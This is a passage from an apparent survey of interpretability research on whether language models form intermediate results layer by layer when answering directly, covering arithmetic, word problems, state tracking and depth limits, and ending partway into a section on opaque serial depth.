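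They confirmed the order for one task that both benchmarks share, giving the Spanish word for an antonym. The English antonym was clearly readable before the Spanish word. But when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director at any layer before the year appeared. Most individual questions also showed either a strong sign of the intermediate value or almost none, with its peak reciprocal rank at least 0.5 or below 0.1 in 82% of them. An average over 500 prompts, such as the one Yang and colleagues plotted, can hide a split like this, because a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 may mean that the word ranks second in every prompt or that it ranks first in half of them and very low in the rest.

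Across tasks, whether the intermediate value appeared was only weakly related to whether the model answered correctly (r² = 0.22), and the value was also readable in many questions that the model got wrong. It appeared less in tasks where the input maps more directly to the answer. To measure this directness, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift that moves the vector of each input word close to the output vector of its answer. The better such a shift worked for a task, the less the model showed an intermediate value (r² = 0.65). They suggest that the model learned the tasks where the shift worked well as one association during training. This is a correlation over a dozen tasks, but four other models showed a similar one.

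They also tested whether the model uses the intermediate word, which Yang and colleagues' experiments do not test. For one word, they saved a hidden state from the antonym-to-German task, at the layer and token where the English antonym was most readable, and inserted it into the antonym-to-Spanish task for a different word. If the later layers translate whichever antonym is present, the score of the saved antonym's Spanish translation should rise. It rose by 0.20, and the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The score of the saved antonym's German translation rose by 0.24, so the saved state must also have held something specific to German, either the German word or the rule for producing it. Even so, the rise in the Spanish translation's score is the most direct evidence that a model finishes the antonym before it translates.

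The same intervention had smaller effects in tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive. It could not settle the case in which the director was missing, because the intervention needs two tasks that share a first step, and only one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks starts from a film.

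## In arithmetic answered directly, do partial results appear before the answer?

It is easier to tell whether an intermediate result is a separate step in arithmetic than in translation, because the 12 in Tom's question is a different number from the 7, while "slow" and "lento" have the same meaning. In expressions with two operations, the partial result often becomes readable before the answer. The evidence from longer chains of additions and subtractions is less clear. Partial results appeared one after another in a model that researchers had trained to leave out its written steps. In an ordinary chat model they barely appeared at the last token, but the model may have held them at earlier tokens. There is almost no evidence about partial results in word problems with several steps.

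### Carries and digits in one addition

To add 278 and 356 by hand, we add 8 and 6, write down the 4 and carry the 1 into the tens column. The carry is an intermediate value, because the tens digit of the answer depends on it and the question doesn't state it. We can therefore test layer order even with a single addition.

In *Addition in Four Movements*, the researcher ran such a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 chat model with 32 layers, using a separate linear probe for each layer at the last token before the answer. Information about the addition became readable in this order:

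- **Form of the sum.** By layer 14, probes trained on two-digit additions could tell apart a + b, b + a and a + a in four-digit additions almost perfectly.
- **Carries and the sum.** Accuracy rose from about layer 14 for the carries and sharply around layer 16 for the sum, and both were close to 100% by layer 19.
- **Individual digits of the sum.** Accuracy became high and stable only after about layer 28.
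- **The answer token.** In 1,000 additions, the logit lens never ranked the correct token first before layer 23, and it most often did so for the first time at layer 30.

The carries and the sum appear almost simultaneously, but this may not count against the layer-order prediction. The sum probe only had to choose among ten consecutive sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. That digit doesn't depend on any carry. For example, 278 + 356 ends in 4 because 8 + 6 does. The probe could therefore succeed before the model had computed the carries.

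It is also doubtful that the individual digits appear late. The sum probe had to find the units digit too, yet the two kinds of probe succeeded about ten layers apart. One likely reason is that the digit probes had 1,000 examples, while each set of ten sums had 4,000.

The carries give a slightly better test because they can depend on one another. Accuracy peaked at about layer 18 for the carry out of the units column, 19 for the tens and 19 to 20 for the hundreds, which is the order used in written addition. But the carry out of the tens column depends on the units carry only when the two tens digits add up to 9, which happens for a tenth of random digit pairs. Gaps of one layer are also weak evidence, and the study includes no interventions, which it lists as a limitation.

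The answer token may appear to come last partly because the logit lens can miss information in earlier layers. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), probes on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, decoded column sums and carries with more than 80% accuracy from about layer 24, while the lens showed nothing meaningful until layer 30. Using the lens alone would therefore place the calculation about six layers too late.

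Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a larger gap in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022 with 44 layers. In additions of larger numbers, the lens did not reliably show the plus sign at the last token until layer 37. But replacing the attention output at that token in layer 14 with the corresponding output from a subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. Information about the operation had therefore reached the last token long before the lens could show it.

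The size of a result also affects the layer where it appears. Baeumel and colleagues found that the correct result first emerged around layer 26 when it was at most 99, and around layers 35 to 40 for larger additions. If a two-step problem has a small intermediate value and a large final one, the intermediate value might appear first just because it is smaller.

### Expressions with two operations

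In 2 + 3 × 3, a model has to multiply before it adds, so the 9 should appear before the 11. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 8,547 expressions of this kind. Each had three numbers from 1 to 9, one addition or subtraction, and one multiplication or division, with the parentheses in different places. The model answered 4,401 correctly, and the analysis covers only those.

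The logit lens ranked the intermediate value first at some layer between 16 and 27 in 2,799 of the 4,401 expressions (63.6%), most often around layers 18 and 19. The value always reached first place after the MLP had run, rather than after attention alone. This fits the simplest account of one step, in which attention brings the numbers together and an MLP combines them.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't say when the final value first became the model's top candidate, but we can infer part of the order. All these answers were correct, so the final value was the top candidate after the last layer. It can't have been the top candidate at the layer where the intermediate value was, unless the two were equal, as in (2 + 3) × 1. The top candidate therefore changed from the intermediate value to the final one, although the final value could have been the top candidate at some earlier layer too.

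Some of the 2,799 hits may not reflect calculation. When one of two multiplied numbers is 1, the product equals the other number, so the lens could show the "intermediate value" because the model had copied a number from the question. That applies to 17 of the 81 possible pairs of numbers from 1 to 9. A good control would be the result of doing the wrong step first, which is 5 in 2 + 3 × 3. If the lens ranked the 5 first nearly as often as the 9, the 63.6% would be weak evidence about the order of the operations. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't report how often the lens ranked the wrong step's result first.

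They also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate value as a number, and it was already accurate after layer 0, the first layer. This is very unlikely to mean that the model had finished the multiplication there. A linear probe can approximate a product by adding:

b × c ≈ 5b + 5c − 25

For random numbers from 1 to 9, this approximation explains 88% of the variance in the product. When the intermediate value is a sum or difference, adding or subtracting the inputs gives it exactly. The probe would therefore score well on a state that held only the two inputs. If we had used this probe to find the earliest decodable layer, we would have placed the intermediate value at the very start of the model.

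The interventions show that the model needs attention in the lower layers. Removing the output of attention at layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong, while removing it at any layer after 19 had little effect. So the necessary information had probably reached the last token by about the layer where the intermediate value usually appeared. In a second intervention, the researchers swapped part of the hidden states of the plus and multiplication signs. In several cases this changed the model's top answer to the result of doing the operations in the wrong order, such as 35 instead of 23 for 3 + 4 × 5. The states of the operators influence which operation the model does first, but the swap doesn't test whether the model calculates the final value from the intermediate one.

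### Chains of assignments

With only one intermediate value, researchers can't see whether a model works through several steps in order. Yu's study from late 2024 is the best-known attempt to do so in arithmetic. Its problems look like short computer programs:

E=8; D=E-5; C=D+2; B=C+5; A=B-1

The model has to give the value of A. The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9, and Yu calls this a five-step problem, although only four steps involve a calculation. For each layer and each value, Yu trained a probe on the state at the last token, using 1,600 problems for training and 400 for testing.

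Yu tested two models. One was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Yu simply told to answer directly. Yu chose it because models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve these problems without written steps if they hadn't been trained to do so. The other was the Mistral 7B model that other researchers had trained to leave out its steps, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

In Qwen, the probes rarely detected the intermediate values, and the curve for the final value rose steeply in the last layers, apparently without the model having completed any earlier step.

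In Mistral, where the values became readable one after another, the steps moved to later layers as the problems got longer. The second value became readable around layer 20 in three-step problems and around layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model did not reach the fourth and fifth values within its 32 layers, an early example of depth limiting latent computation. Its accuracy fell from 78.2% with three steps to 31.9% with four and 4.8% with five, which is no better than guessing among the 20 possible values.

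The delay of the second value is odd, because calculating it takes the same two equations in every problem. If the model had worked out D as soon as it read "D=E-5", later equations could not have changed the layer where this happened, since no state receives information from later tokens. At the last token, Yu may therefore have measured a calculation that Mistral does at the end, or a copy of the value that arrives in a later layer when there is more text to search.

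Yu also changed the format of the problems without making the calculation harder. One version listed the equations in reverse, from A=B-1 down to E=8, and the other divided every number by ten. The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers.

| Model | Steps | Original | Equations reversed | Numbers divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (trained) | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral (trained) | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
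| Mistral (trained) | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen (instructed) | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen (instructed) | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen (instructed) | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

Reversing the equations hurt both models badly. In Mistral, the probes could then read only the starting value, so the ordered steps that had looked like a general procedure depended on the layout of the problem. Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters were almost always right in every format when they wrote out their steps.

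Yu read these results as evidence that direct answers are unreliable, but reversing the equations also gives evidence about how Qwen found its answers. The answer to any of these chains is the sum of the signed numbers, here 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9. A model could add them all at the last token without working out D, C or B, and the middle values would then be missing, as Yu found. But the sum doesn't depend on the order of the equations, so a model using this method should still do fairly well when they are reversed, whereas Qwen's accuracy on five steps fell from 65.2% to 14.9%.

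The reversed format would do much more harm to a model that works out each variable as it reads the equation, because it doesn't know B yet when it reads A=B-1. This suggests that Qwen did calculate the middle values, at tokens where Yu didn't look, but the evidence is indirect. Programs normally define a variable before using it, so the unfamiliar reversed format could have confused a model using any method. However, decimals in such chains are also unusual, and they lowered Qwen's score by only about six points on five-step problems.

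### Partial results at earlier tokens

Chen, Hu and colleagues looked for partial results at the tokens where Yu did not. In *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024), they argued that a model calculating 13 + 24 + 41 should compute 37 at the second plus sign and use it later. They trained probes on the hidden states at the plus signs and equals sign of long additions, mostly in Qwen-72B, a 2023 model with 80 layers.

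In the layers after about the tenth, the probes' highest accuracy at picking out the running total from ten possible values was 100% at the second plus sign, 99% at the third, 74% at the fourth, 62% at the fifth and 37% at the equals sign. Probes at earlier plus signs also reached high accuracy at lower layers. The layer-order prediction implies this if the model computes its steps at different tokens, but a probe at the equals sign alone would have missed most of this pattern.

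The results look different up to about layer 10, where accuracy peaked at between 75% and 92% at all five positions. It then dropped almost to zero before rising again. Chen and colleagues think the lower layers calculate the formula whatever the task, and that later layers redo the calculation to suit the task. In support, they found that telling the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple" left the early accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy in later layers.

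This early peak may come partly from the probe. The main probe was a small neural network with a hidden layer, which is better than a linear probe at adding up inputs that the state holds separately. It read the final total with 75% accuracy in the first ten layers but only 37% in the later ones, which would be strange if the model had already found the total and needed it for its answer. Linear probes also succeeded in the lower layers, but a sum is the calculation a linear probe can most easily do itself.

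One of their checks can't support their conclusion that the lower layers really calculate the formula's value. They replaced the last plus sign in the formula with a minus sign and found that the probe's accuracy at the second plus sign hardly changed. But the minus sign comes after the second plus sign, so the state they read could not have contained any information about it.

To test whether the model uses the running totals, Chen and colleagues stopped all tokens after the first plus sign from attending to the first number. Information about that number could then reach the answer only through the first plus sign. Qwen-72B still answered some additions correctly, although far fewer than usual, so the plus sign can pass on information used in the answer. But the running total at the first plus sign is just the first number, so the model may only have copied it. Blocking attention to the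 first two numbers, but not to the second plus sign, would test whether their sum reaches the answer.

Chen and colleagues also followed partial sums at a single token. For a + b + c + d, the probe's accuracy peaked first for c + d, several layers later for b + c + d, and last for the full sum. Because all three were measured at the same token, a difference in position can't explain the order. But these partial sums start from the right, whereas the running totals at the plus signs start from the left. A model that had stored a + b + c at the third plus sign would only need to add d. The two findings correspond to different procedures, and Chen and colleagues don't show which one produces the answer. They ruled out a third, in which the model adds a + b and c + d separately and then adds the results.

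More recent evidence also places intermediate values at earlier tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), a difference between two numbers became readable by a linear probe after layer 7, at the 27th token of the prompt. At the 57th token, where a probe could read the other number the calculation needed, a probe for the difference did worse than always guessing the average.

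*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) did something similar for DeepSeek V3, a much larger model than most in this field. The questions required the model to recall a number, such as a date or a quantity, and add another to it. The researchers put filler tokens, such as rows of dots or the alphabet, between the question and the answer. In 84.8% of 3,239 correctly answered questions, the recalled number was one of the two most prominent numbers decoded from the filler tokens. When the recalled number was not one of these two, the top tokens were usually another number from the same calculation or a value one too high or too low. These figures combine readings, so they show that a large model holds an intermediate value before it answers, but not at which layer the value appears relative to the answer.

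Not every model needs earlier tokens for its partial results. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had Llama 3 8B add three numbers from 0 to 100, which it normally does with 99.4% accuracy. They then restricted the model in three ways:

1. For about the first 15 layers, they prevented tokens from using information about the other numbers. They did this by replacing each token's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere.
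2. For the next two layers, they let the last token attend to the other tokens, while every other token could attend only to itself (and to the marker at the start of the text, without which the model fails).
3. After that, the last token also had to work alone.

Under these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems it had previously got right. No token before the last could combine the first two numbers, so the model must have done all the addition at the last token, in the upper half of its layers. This is strong evidence that Llama 3 8B doesn't need to store a partial sum at an earlier token. The unrestricted model might still do so, since a model may have two ways to reach an answer and the restrictions remove only one. The result also doesn't show whether the model first adds two of the numbers at the last token or adds all three at once.

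The token at which to look for partial results therefore varies. It is the last token in Mamidanna and colleagues' three-number sums, and probably an earlier one in Chen and colleagues' longer sums. Yu's chains lie somewhere in between. Probing them at the end of every equation would be a simple test of Yu's guess that Qwen skipped the middle steps. If the values were missing there too, the guess would be much better supported. A probe can still miss a value that is present, which is why Merin compares prompts that differ in a single digit.

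### Word problems

In Tom's question, the model also has to work out from a story which operations to do. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, using 3,600 simple word problems written from templates. They kept to one or two steps because models often fail longer problems in a single forward pass.

In Llama 3 8B, the operation, such as "+", arrived at the last token around layers 13 and 14, and the numbers arrived around layers 15 and 16. The calculation began there around layer 18, mainly in the MLPs. Patching confirmed the roles of these layers. For example, inserting the state from a problem with the abstract form x − y into a problem that required 5 + 3 made the model calculate 5 − 3 and answer 2.

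This is good evidence that the model determines the operation before it calculates. But the operation and the numbers are inputs to one calculation, not partial results like the 12. A model that answered every problem in one combined step would show the same order. The main example consists of one-step problems, which have no intermediate value to find.

Cheng and colleagues also show why direct answers to longer problems are hard to study. They tested four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without written steps. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points on calculating a given expression, but by only 6.7 on turning a problem into a symbolic expression. In direct answers, then, the models could often identify the right calculation but not carry it out, and partial results belong to that second stage.

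In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) went on to problems that take two or more steps. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of their problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers. In one of the original GSM8K problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day.

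They read the state at the token just before the answer in 1,200 problems that the model solved directly. Besides training probes, they measured how similar these states were between problems with the same outline and between problems with different outlines. The similarities dropped at four layers, which they took as the ends of four stages:

| Stage | Ends at layer | Evidence at that layer |
|---|---|---|
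| Removing the story's details | 22 | Names and objects from the story are no longer readable (accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.53, about chance) |
| Planning the operations | 36 | Patching between problems that differ by one operation |
| Filling in the numbers | 40 | Numbers from the question become readable (accuracy 0.77) |
| Calculating | 80 | The final answer becomes readable (accuracy 0.93) |

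The order was the same in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, at different depths. The evidence for the planning stage is less direct than for the other stages. Their probes showed no clear change at layer 36, so they relied mainly on patching in runs where the model wrote out its steps or had just read a written solution. For the third stage, they also patched runs where the model answered directly. Copying the state before the answer from a version of the problem with different numbers had a larger effect at layer 40 than at layer 39 (0.48 against 0.12, where 1 would be a complete transfer), and most of the increase came from attention.

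Qu and Gomes did not test for a sub-answer in any of these stages. In Janet's problem, the intermediate value is the 9 eggs she has left. They trained probes for the names, the operators, the numbers in the question and the final answer, 18, but not for the 9. If the model computes the 9 and then doubles it, it should do so in the calculating stage, which occupies half of its layers. Within that stage, they followed only the final answer, whose readability rose from chance at layer 40 to 0.93 at layer 80. This result is compatible with two steps, one combined step, or a guess that the model gradually refines.

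The 1,200 problems may not be typical. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 24.1% of the GSM-Symbolic problems directly, compared with 95.0% when it wrote out its steps, and it solved 6.8% directly when the problems had one extra step. The problems it can solve directly are probably shorter or allow a shortcut, so a finding about them would be weak evidence of how the model handles the other three-quarters.

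There is therefore almost no direct evidence about sub-answers in real word problems. Cheng and colleagues used short, artificial problems, Qu and Gomes did not look for sub-answers, and Yu trained Mistral to leave out steps on real word problems but tested layer order on lists of equations. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because GSM-Symbolic has many versions of each problem with different numbers. Researchers could train a probe for the number of eggs left over at every token and layer, compare it with a probe for the money earned, and then swap in the state from a version with a different number of eggs left to see whether the answer changes to match.

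## How many dependent steps fit into a model's layers?

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take in a direct answer, because each step needs an input that an earlier layer has produced. The models researchers have examined seem to fit in far fewer steps than they have layers. But the limit applies only to steps that depend on each other. A model can often regroup a long calculation so that most of it happens in parallel, and then the intermediate values that a layer-order test is meant to detect may never form.

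### What the layers allow

A *round* is a set of calculations that a model can do at the same time because none of them needs another's result. A round that combines values from different tokens usually takes a whole layer, since attention has to fetch the values before an MLP can combine them. A 32-layer model can therefore run at most about 32 rounds in one forward pass. Strictly, the equations allow 64 dependent operations, one per sublayer, but attention can do only simple calculations by itself. One round can also cover several arithmetic operations. For example, an MLP that had learned a table of results for small numbers could go from 3, 4 and 5 to Tom's 7 in a single round, without first calculating the 12.

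Real models probably complete far fewer dependent steps. One step can take several layers. In Cheng and colleagues' one-step word problems, the calculation began about five layers after the operation had reached the last token. The layers that hold a fact may also come before the layer where the model determines which fact to retrieve, a problem that back-patching tries to fix. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* also suggests that a model has to reserve its lowest layers for assembling words from tokens to stay good at ordinary language.

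If the first eight and last eight layers of a 32-layer model do other work, and each step takes five layers, the model has room for three steps. Yu's trained Mistral, which has 32 layers, ran out of layers on five-step problems. Small models trained only on chains of facts came much closer to the limit, using about one layer per hop.

### Eight numbers in three rounds

Suppose a model has to answer 6 + 2 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 8 + 5 + 4 directly. If it keeps a running total, each addition needs the previous total, so the seven additions take seven rounds. If it adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, and keeps adding the results in pairs, the seven additions fit into three rounds.

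| Round | Running total | Pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8, 16, 11, 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 24, 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 27 | |
| 5 | 35 | |
| 6 | 40 | |
| 7 | 44 | |

If the model keeps a running total, seven values should become readable in seven successive layers or groups of layers. If it adds the numbers in pairs, four values should become readable together, then two, then the answer. In the second case, a researcher who had trained probes only for the running totals would find 8, 24 and 44 in the expected order but would never find 15, 27, 35 or 40. The model might then seem to have guessed, although it had done all seven additions.

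In a variant of pairing, every token computes its own running total. After the first round, each token holds the sum of its number and the one before it. After the second, it holds the sum of up to four numbers ending with its own, and after the third, up to eight. All the running totals are then complete, but 27, 35, 40 and 44 appear in the same round, each at a different token. A probe at the last token would find 9, then 20, then 44, of which only 44 is a running total.

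A model could also, in principle, compute the whole sum in one round. Attention can average the eight numbers, which gives 5.5, and an MLP can multiply that average by eight. There would then be no intermediate values to find.

The evidence on ordinary addition doesn't favour pairing. Chen and colleagues ruled it out for sums of four numbers in a 2023 model. But the advantage of pairing grows quickly with the length of the sum. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 rounds with a running total and 10 with pairing.

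### Regrouping steps that aren't sums

Pairing works for sums because the grouping doesn't change the result. It can also work when each step does something different to the previous result. For example, starting from 4, the instructions "multiply by 3 and add 2, then multiply by 5 and add 1" give 14 and then 71. A model can instead merge the two instructions into "multiply by 15 and add 11" and apply that to 4, which gives 71 without computing 14. If there are more instructions, it can merge them in pairs too.

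Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved a general version of this. They considered any system that has a fixed set of possible states and moves between them by a rule:

new state = δ(old state, next input).

Some tasks require tracking a state that changes at each step, such as the last digit of a running total or a piece's position on a board. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* shows that if the state has a fixed number of possible values, a transformer (the type of network behind these language models) can track it through T updates with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. The paper calls any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a *shortcut*.

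Some shortcuts need even fewer layers. A model can tell whether a list contains an even number of ones in a single layer, where attention adds up the list and the MLP checks whether the sum is even. For a large class of systems, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the input is. The exceptions include systems that can put five objects into any order, which need more layers as the input grows, assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. When Liu, Ash and colleagues trained shallow transformers on such systems, the models learned shortcuts, but these worked poorly on input lengths not covered in training.

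In their general construction, the size of the hidden states grows with the number of possible states, and the size of the MLPs grows with its square. The construction needs a much wider network for a chain of facts about 500 people than for a last digit, which has ten possible values, because a merged instruction such as "the teacher of the instructor of" has to specify an outcome for every person.

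Two theorems about chains give different layer requirements, partly because they assume the facts are stored in different places. Yao and colleagues proved that the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that a model with one attention head per layer and hidden states of fixed size can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is 5 layers for 8 hops and 11 for 1,000. The logarithmic result applies when the whole chain is in the prompt, so each token can double its reach with every layer, as in pointer doubling. In Yao and colleagues' questions, the facts are in the model's weights, and the tokens after the name contain only relations. A token that holds "teacher of" has no particular person to look up until an earlier hop supplies one.

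### What models learn when they track changes

To find out which method trained models use, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements, as in a shell game. The models had to give the order of the objects after every move. Li and colleagues first worked out what a probe should find for each method, if it tries to read the current order at every token:

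| Method | Share of T tokens with a readable order after layer l |
|---|---|
| One move at a time | l / T |
| Merging moves in pairs | 2^l / T |
| All moves at once | Almost none, then all of them after a fixed number of layers |

With 16 moves, the order should be readable after layer 4 at 4 of the 16 tokens if the model applies one move per layer, and at all 16 tokens if it combines moves in pairs at each layer.

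They combined this with a patching test. They changed the first move so that the model would give a different final order, then restored the original hidden states for the first few tokens after a given layer. If the model merges moves in pairs, the stretch of tokens they must restore to recover the original answer should double with each layer.

Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes, architectures and pretraining merged moves in pairs, and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or a fully parallel method. Some models used pairing alone. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which takes a fixed number of layers and rules out half of the possible orders, and then used pairing to find the right one among the rest. Which method a model learned varied strongly between training runs, and the second was less reliable on long sequences.

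These models were trained on this task and had to output an answer at every token, which encouraged them to hold a separate answer at each one. An ordinary model that answers a single question about a series of moves may work differently. Still, the trained models learned a shallower method each time on a task that looks sequential, so the lack of a step-by-step order isn't enough to show that a model is guessing.

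### Do later steps use later layers in pretrained models?

Csordás and colleagues studied this question in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They ran ten GSM8K problems through Llama 3.1 70B with and without one layer and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. They took the largest change over all tokens, so that a layer would still count if the model needed it only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the upper half changed later layers much less than skipping one in the lower half, although it still affected the output. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, layers in the upper half made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top.

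Csordás and colleagues concluded that the lower half of a model's layers gathers information and may build on its own results, while the upper half mainly adjusts next-token probabilities. If so, an 80-layer model has at most about 40 layers for dependent steps.

They then looked for the steps themselves using *residual erasure*. They replaced one token's hidden state after one layer with an average state, which carries no information about the question, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model calculates step by step, it should still need the numbers for the last step at layers where it no longer needs those for the first. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network, whichever step they belonged to. In a two-hop question the pattern was less clear, but the upper half of the network still did nothing that mattered for the answer.

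This finding doesn't rule out step-by-step computation at the last token. A model that first collects every number there and then calculates one step at a time would also stop needing all the earlier tokens at about the same layer. Mamidanna and colleagues showed that Llama 3 8B can do the whole calculation for a three-number sum at the last token. The erasure test can detect when a token's information has moved on, but not the order in which the last token uses it. The layer-skipping result is stronger evidence against a long sequence of steps in the upper half of the layers.

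Csordás and colleagues also computed a *depth score* for questions of different difficulty. If e(l) is the measured effect of layer l on later tokens, the score is

depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l),

an average layer number in which influential layers count for more. It should rise if harder questions make more use of higher layers. It stayed about the same from the easiest to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for different numbers of hops in MQuAKE, with 20 examples for each level.

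The score counts only effects on later tokens, so it excludes the calculation at the token just before the answer, which determines the answer's first word. Yao and colleagues' model did all four of its lookups at that token. A small difference in depth would also be hard to detect with 20 examples. If a model merged steps in pairs, going from two steps to four would add only one round.

Other results from Csordás and colleagues suggest that the model's training matters. Qwen 3 32B, unlike the other models, used all its layers, but the number it used didn't depend on the step. Its lower layers seemed to accumulate information within each token until about layer 40, where the model began to combine it across tokens. Models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, most clearly when the layers shared weights. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same problems had a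 marginal effect, confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

### Family stories with one-word answers

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* partly disagrees with these conclusions. The researchers objected to averaging over all answer tokens and wanted closer control over difficulty. Each of their test stories gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the answer is a single token.

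They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, using the logit lens at the last token. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, and stayed low. In four larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. They also changed one relation in a story and patched in the original hidden states to see when the information moved. In longer stories, the information left the token naming the relation at an earlier layer, so the model spent more layers mixing information across tokens.

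The researchers call this limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their depth, and it is weaker still as evidence of ordered steps. They didn't look for the intermediate relations, such as who Elizabeth is to John's father halfway through a longer chain. The order in which models took in the relations was also largely inconsistent, except that most took in the last one last. With a longer story, the answer can become readable in a later layer because the model needs more steps, or because it takes longer to settle on an answer to any hard question.

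The evidence became clearer after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on such stories. When they updated all the weights, accuracy rose at higher layers for long chains than for short ones. When they updated only a small set of weights in the attention sublayers, accuracy rose at about the same layer for every length. Only this second group solved chains of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training. The researchers suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had spread the computation for the trained lengths over all their layers, leaving none for longer chains.

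### More layers for longer deductions

If models struggle to answer directly because they have too few layers, adding layers should help. Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested this with logic problems in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "if A and C, then E", and asks whether another statement follows. One way to solve it is to derive everything that follows from the facts, then everything that follows from those results, and so on. The *proof depth* is the number of rounds needed to reach the statement. A round can contain many deductions, so proof depth counts only the steps that must happen one after another.

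Vompa and Tammet trained small models from scratch on problems with proof depths of up to 6, both with and without written steps. An 8-layer model has enough layers in principle for six dependent steps, but it did worse when answering directly than when writing out the steps. As the number of layers increased to 128, direct answers caught up at these depths. Written steps remained better at depths of 7 to 12, which were not in the training data.

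Training on both the direct answer and the written proof raised direct accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points for proof depths of up to 6, but the full benefit required at least as many layers as the proof depth. This is consistent with a minimum of one layer per round, though the gap between 8 and 128 layers suggests that reliable deduction takes many more. Probes also predicted which intermediate statements were provable more accurately in models with more layers. This result compares different models, so it doesn't show that the intermediate statements became readable in order within any one model.

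The setup helped the model in two ways. Every token could attend to the whole problem, including later tokens, which isn't possible in ordinary language models. The input also marked each token's logical role, such as the conclusion of a rule, which an ordinary model would have to use layers to work out.

### A ceiling on unwritten computation

Layer counts are a crude way to compare models, because one architecture can do more within a layer than another. *Opaque serial depth*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, instead measures the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They count elementary operations, each of which takes two 32-bit values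 and returns one. For a standard model with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens,

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n operations in a row. For a model with 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the result is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in written steps exceeds 17,000.

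When a model writes out its reasoning, each written token ends the chain, so a long written solution has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass. A token counts this way only if it comes from a model that learned to predict human text and later training hasn't turned it into a code for something else. The text doesn't have to be clear or honest for its tokens to count. The measure is worth tracking because it would rise steeply if developers switched to models that reason in hidden states.

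The figure of 6,880 is an upper limit on elementary operations, about 86 per layer in this example, and can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps. It limits only operations that must happen in sequence. If a model can merge a problem's steps in pairs, each extra round of merging doubles the length of the problem it can handle, so even a low limit can allow very long problems of this kind.

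Outsiders can't calculate the figure for most frontier models, because developers keep the architectures secret. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. They also note reports that Astra may run some of its layers repeatedly, and OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. They consider it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as those earlier models, although it is unclear why its reasoning is harder to monitor.

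Redwood Research's time horizons for direct answers cover frontier models, but they express ability as the time a task takes people. A task can take a long time because it has many independent parts, so a time horizon doesn't measure how many dependent steps a model can take.

### Do loops and hidden reasoning steps bring out the order?

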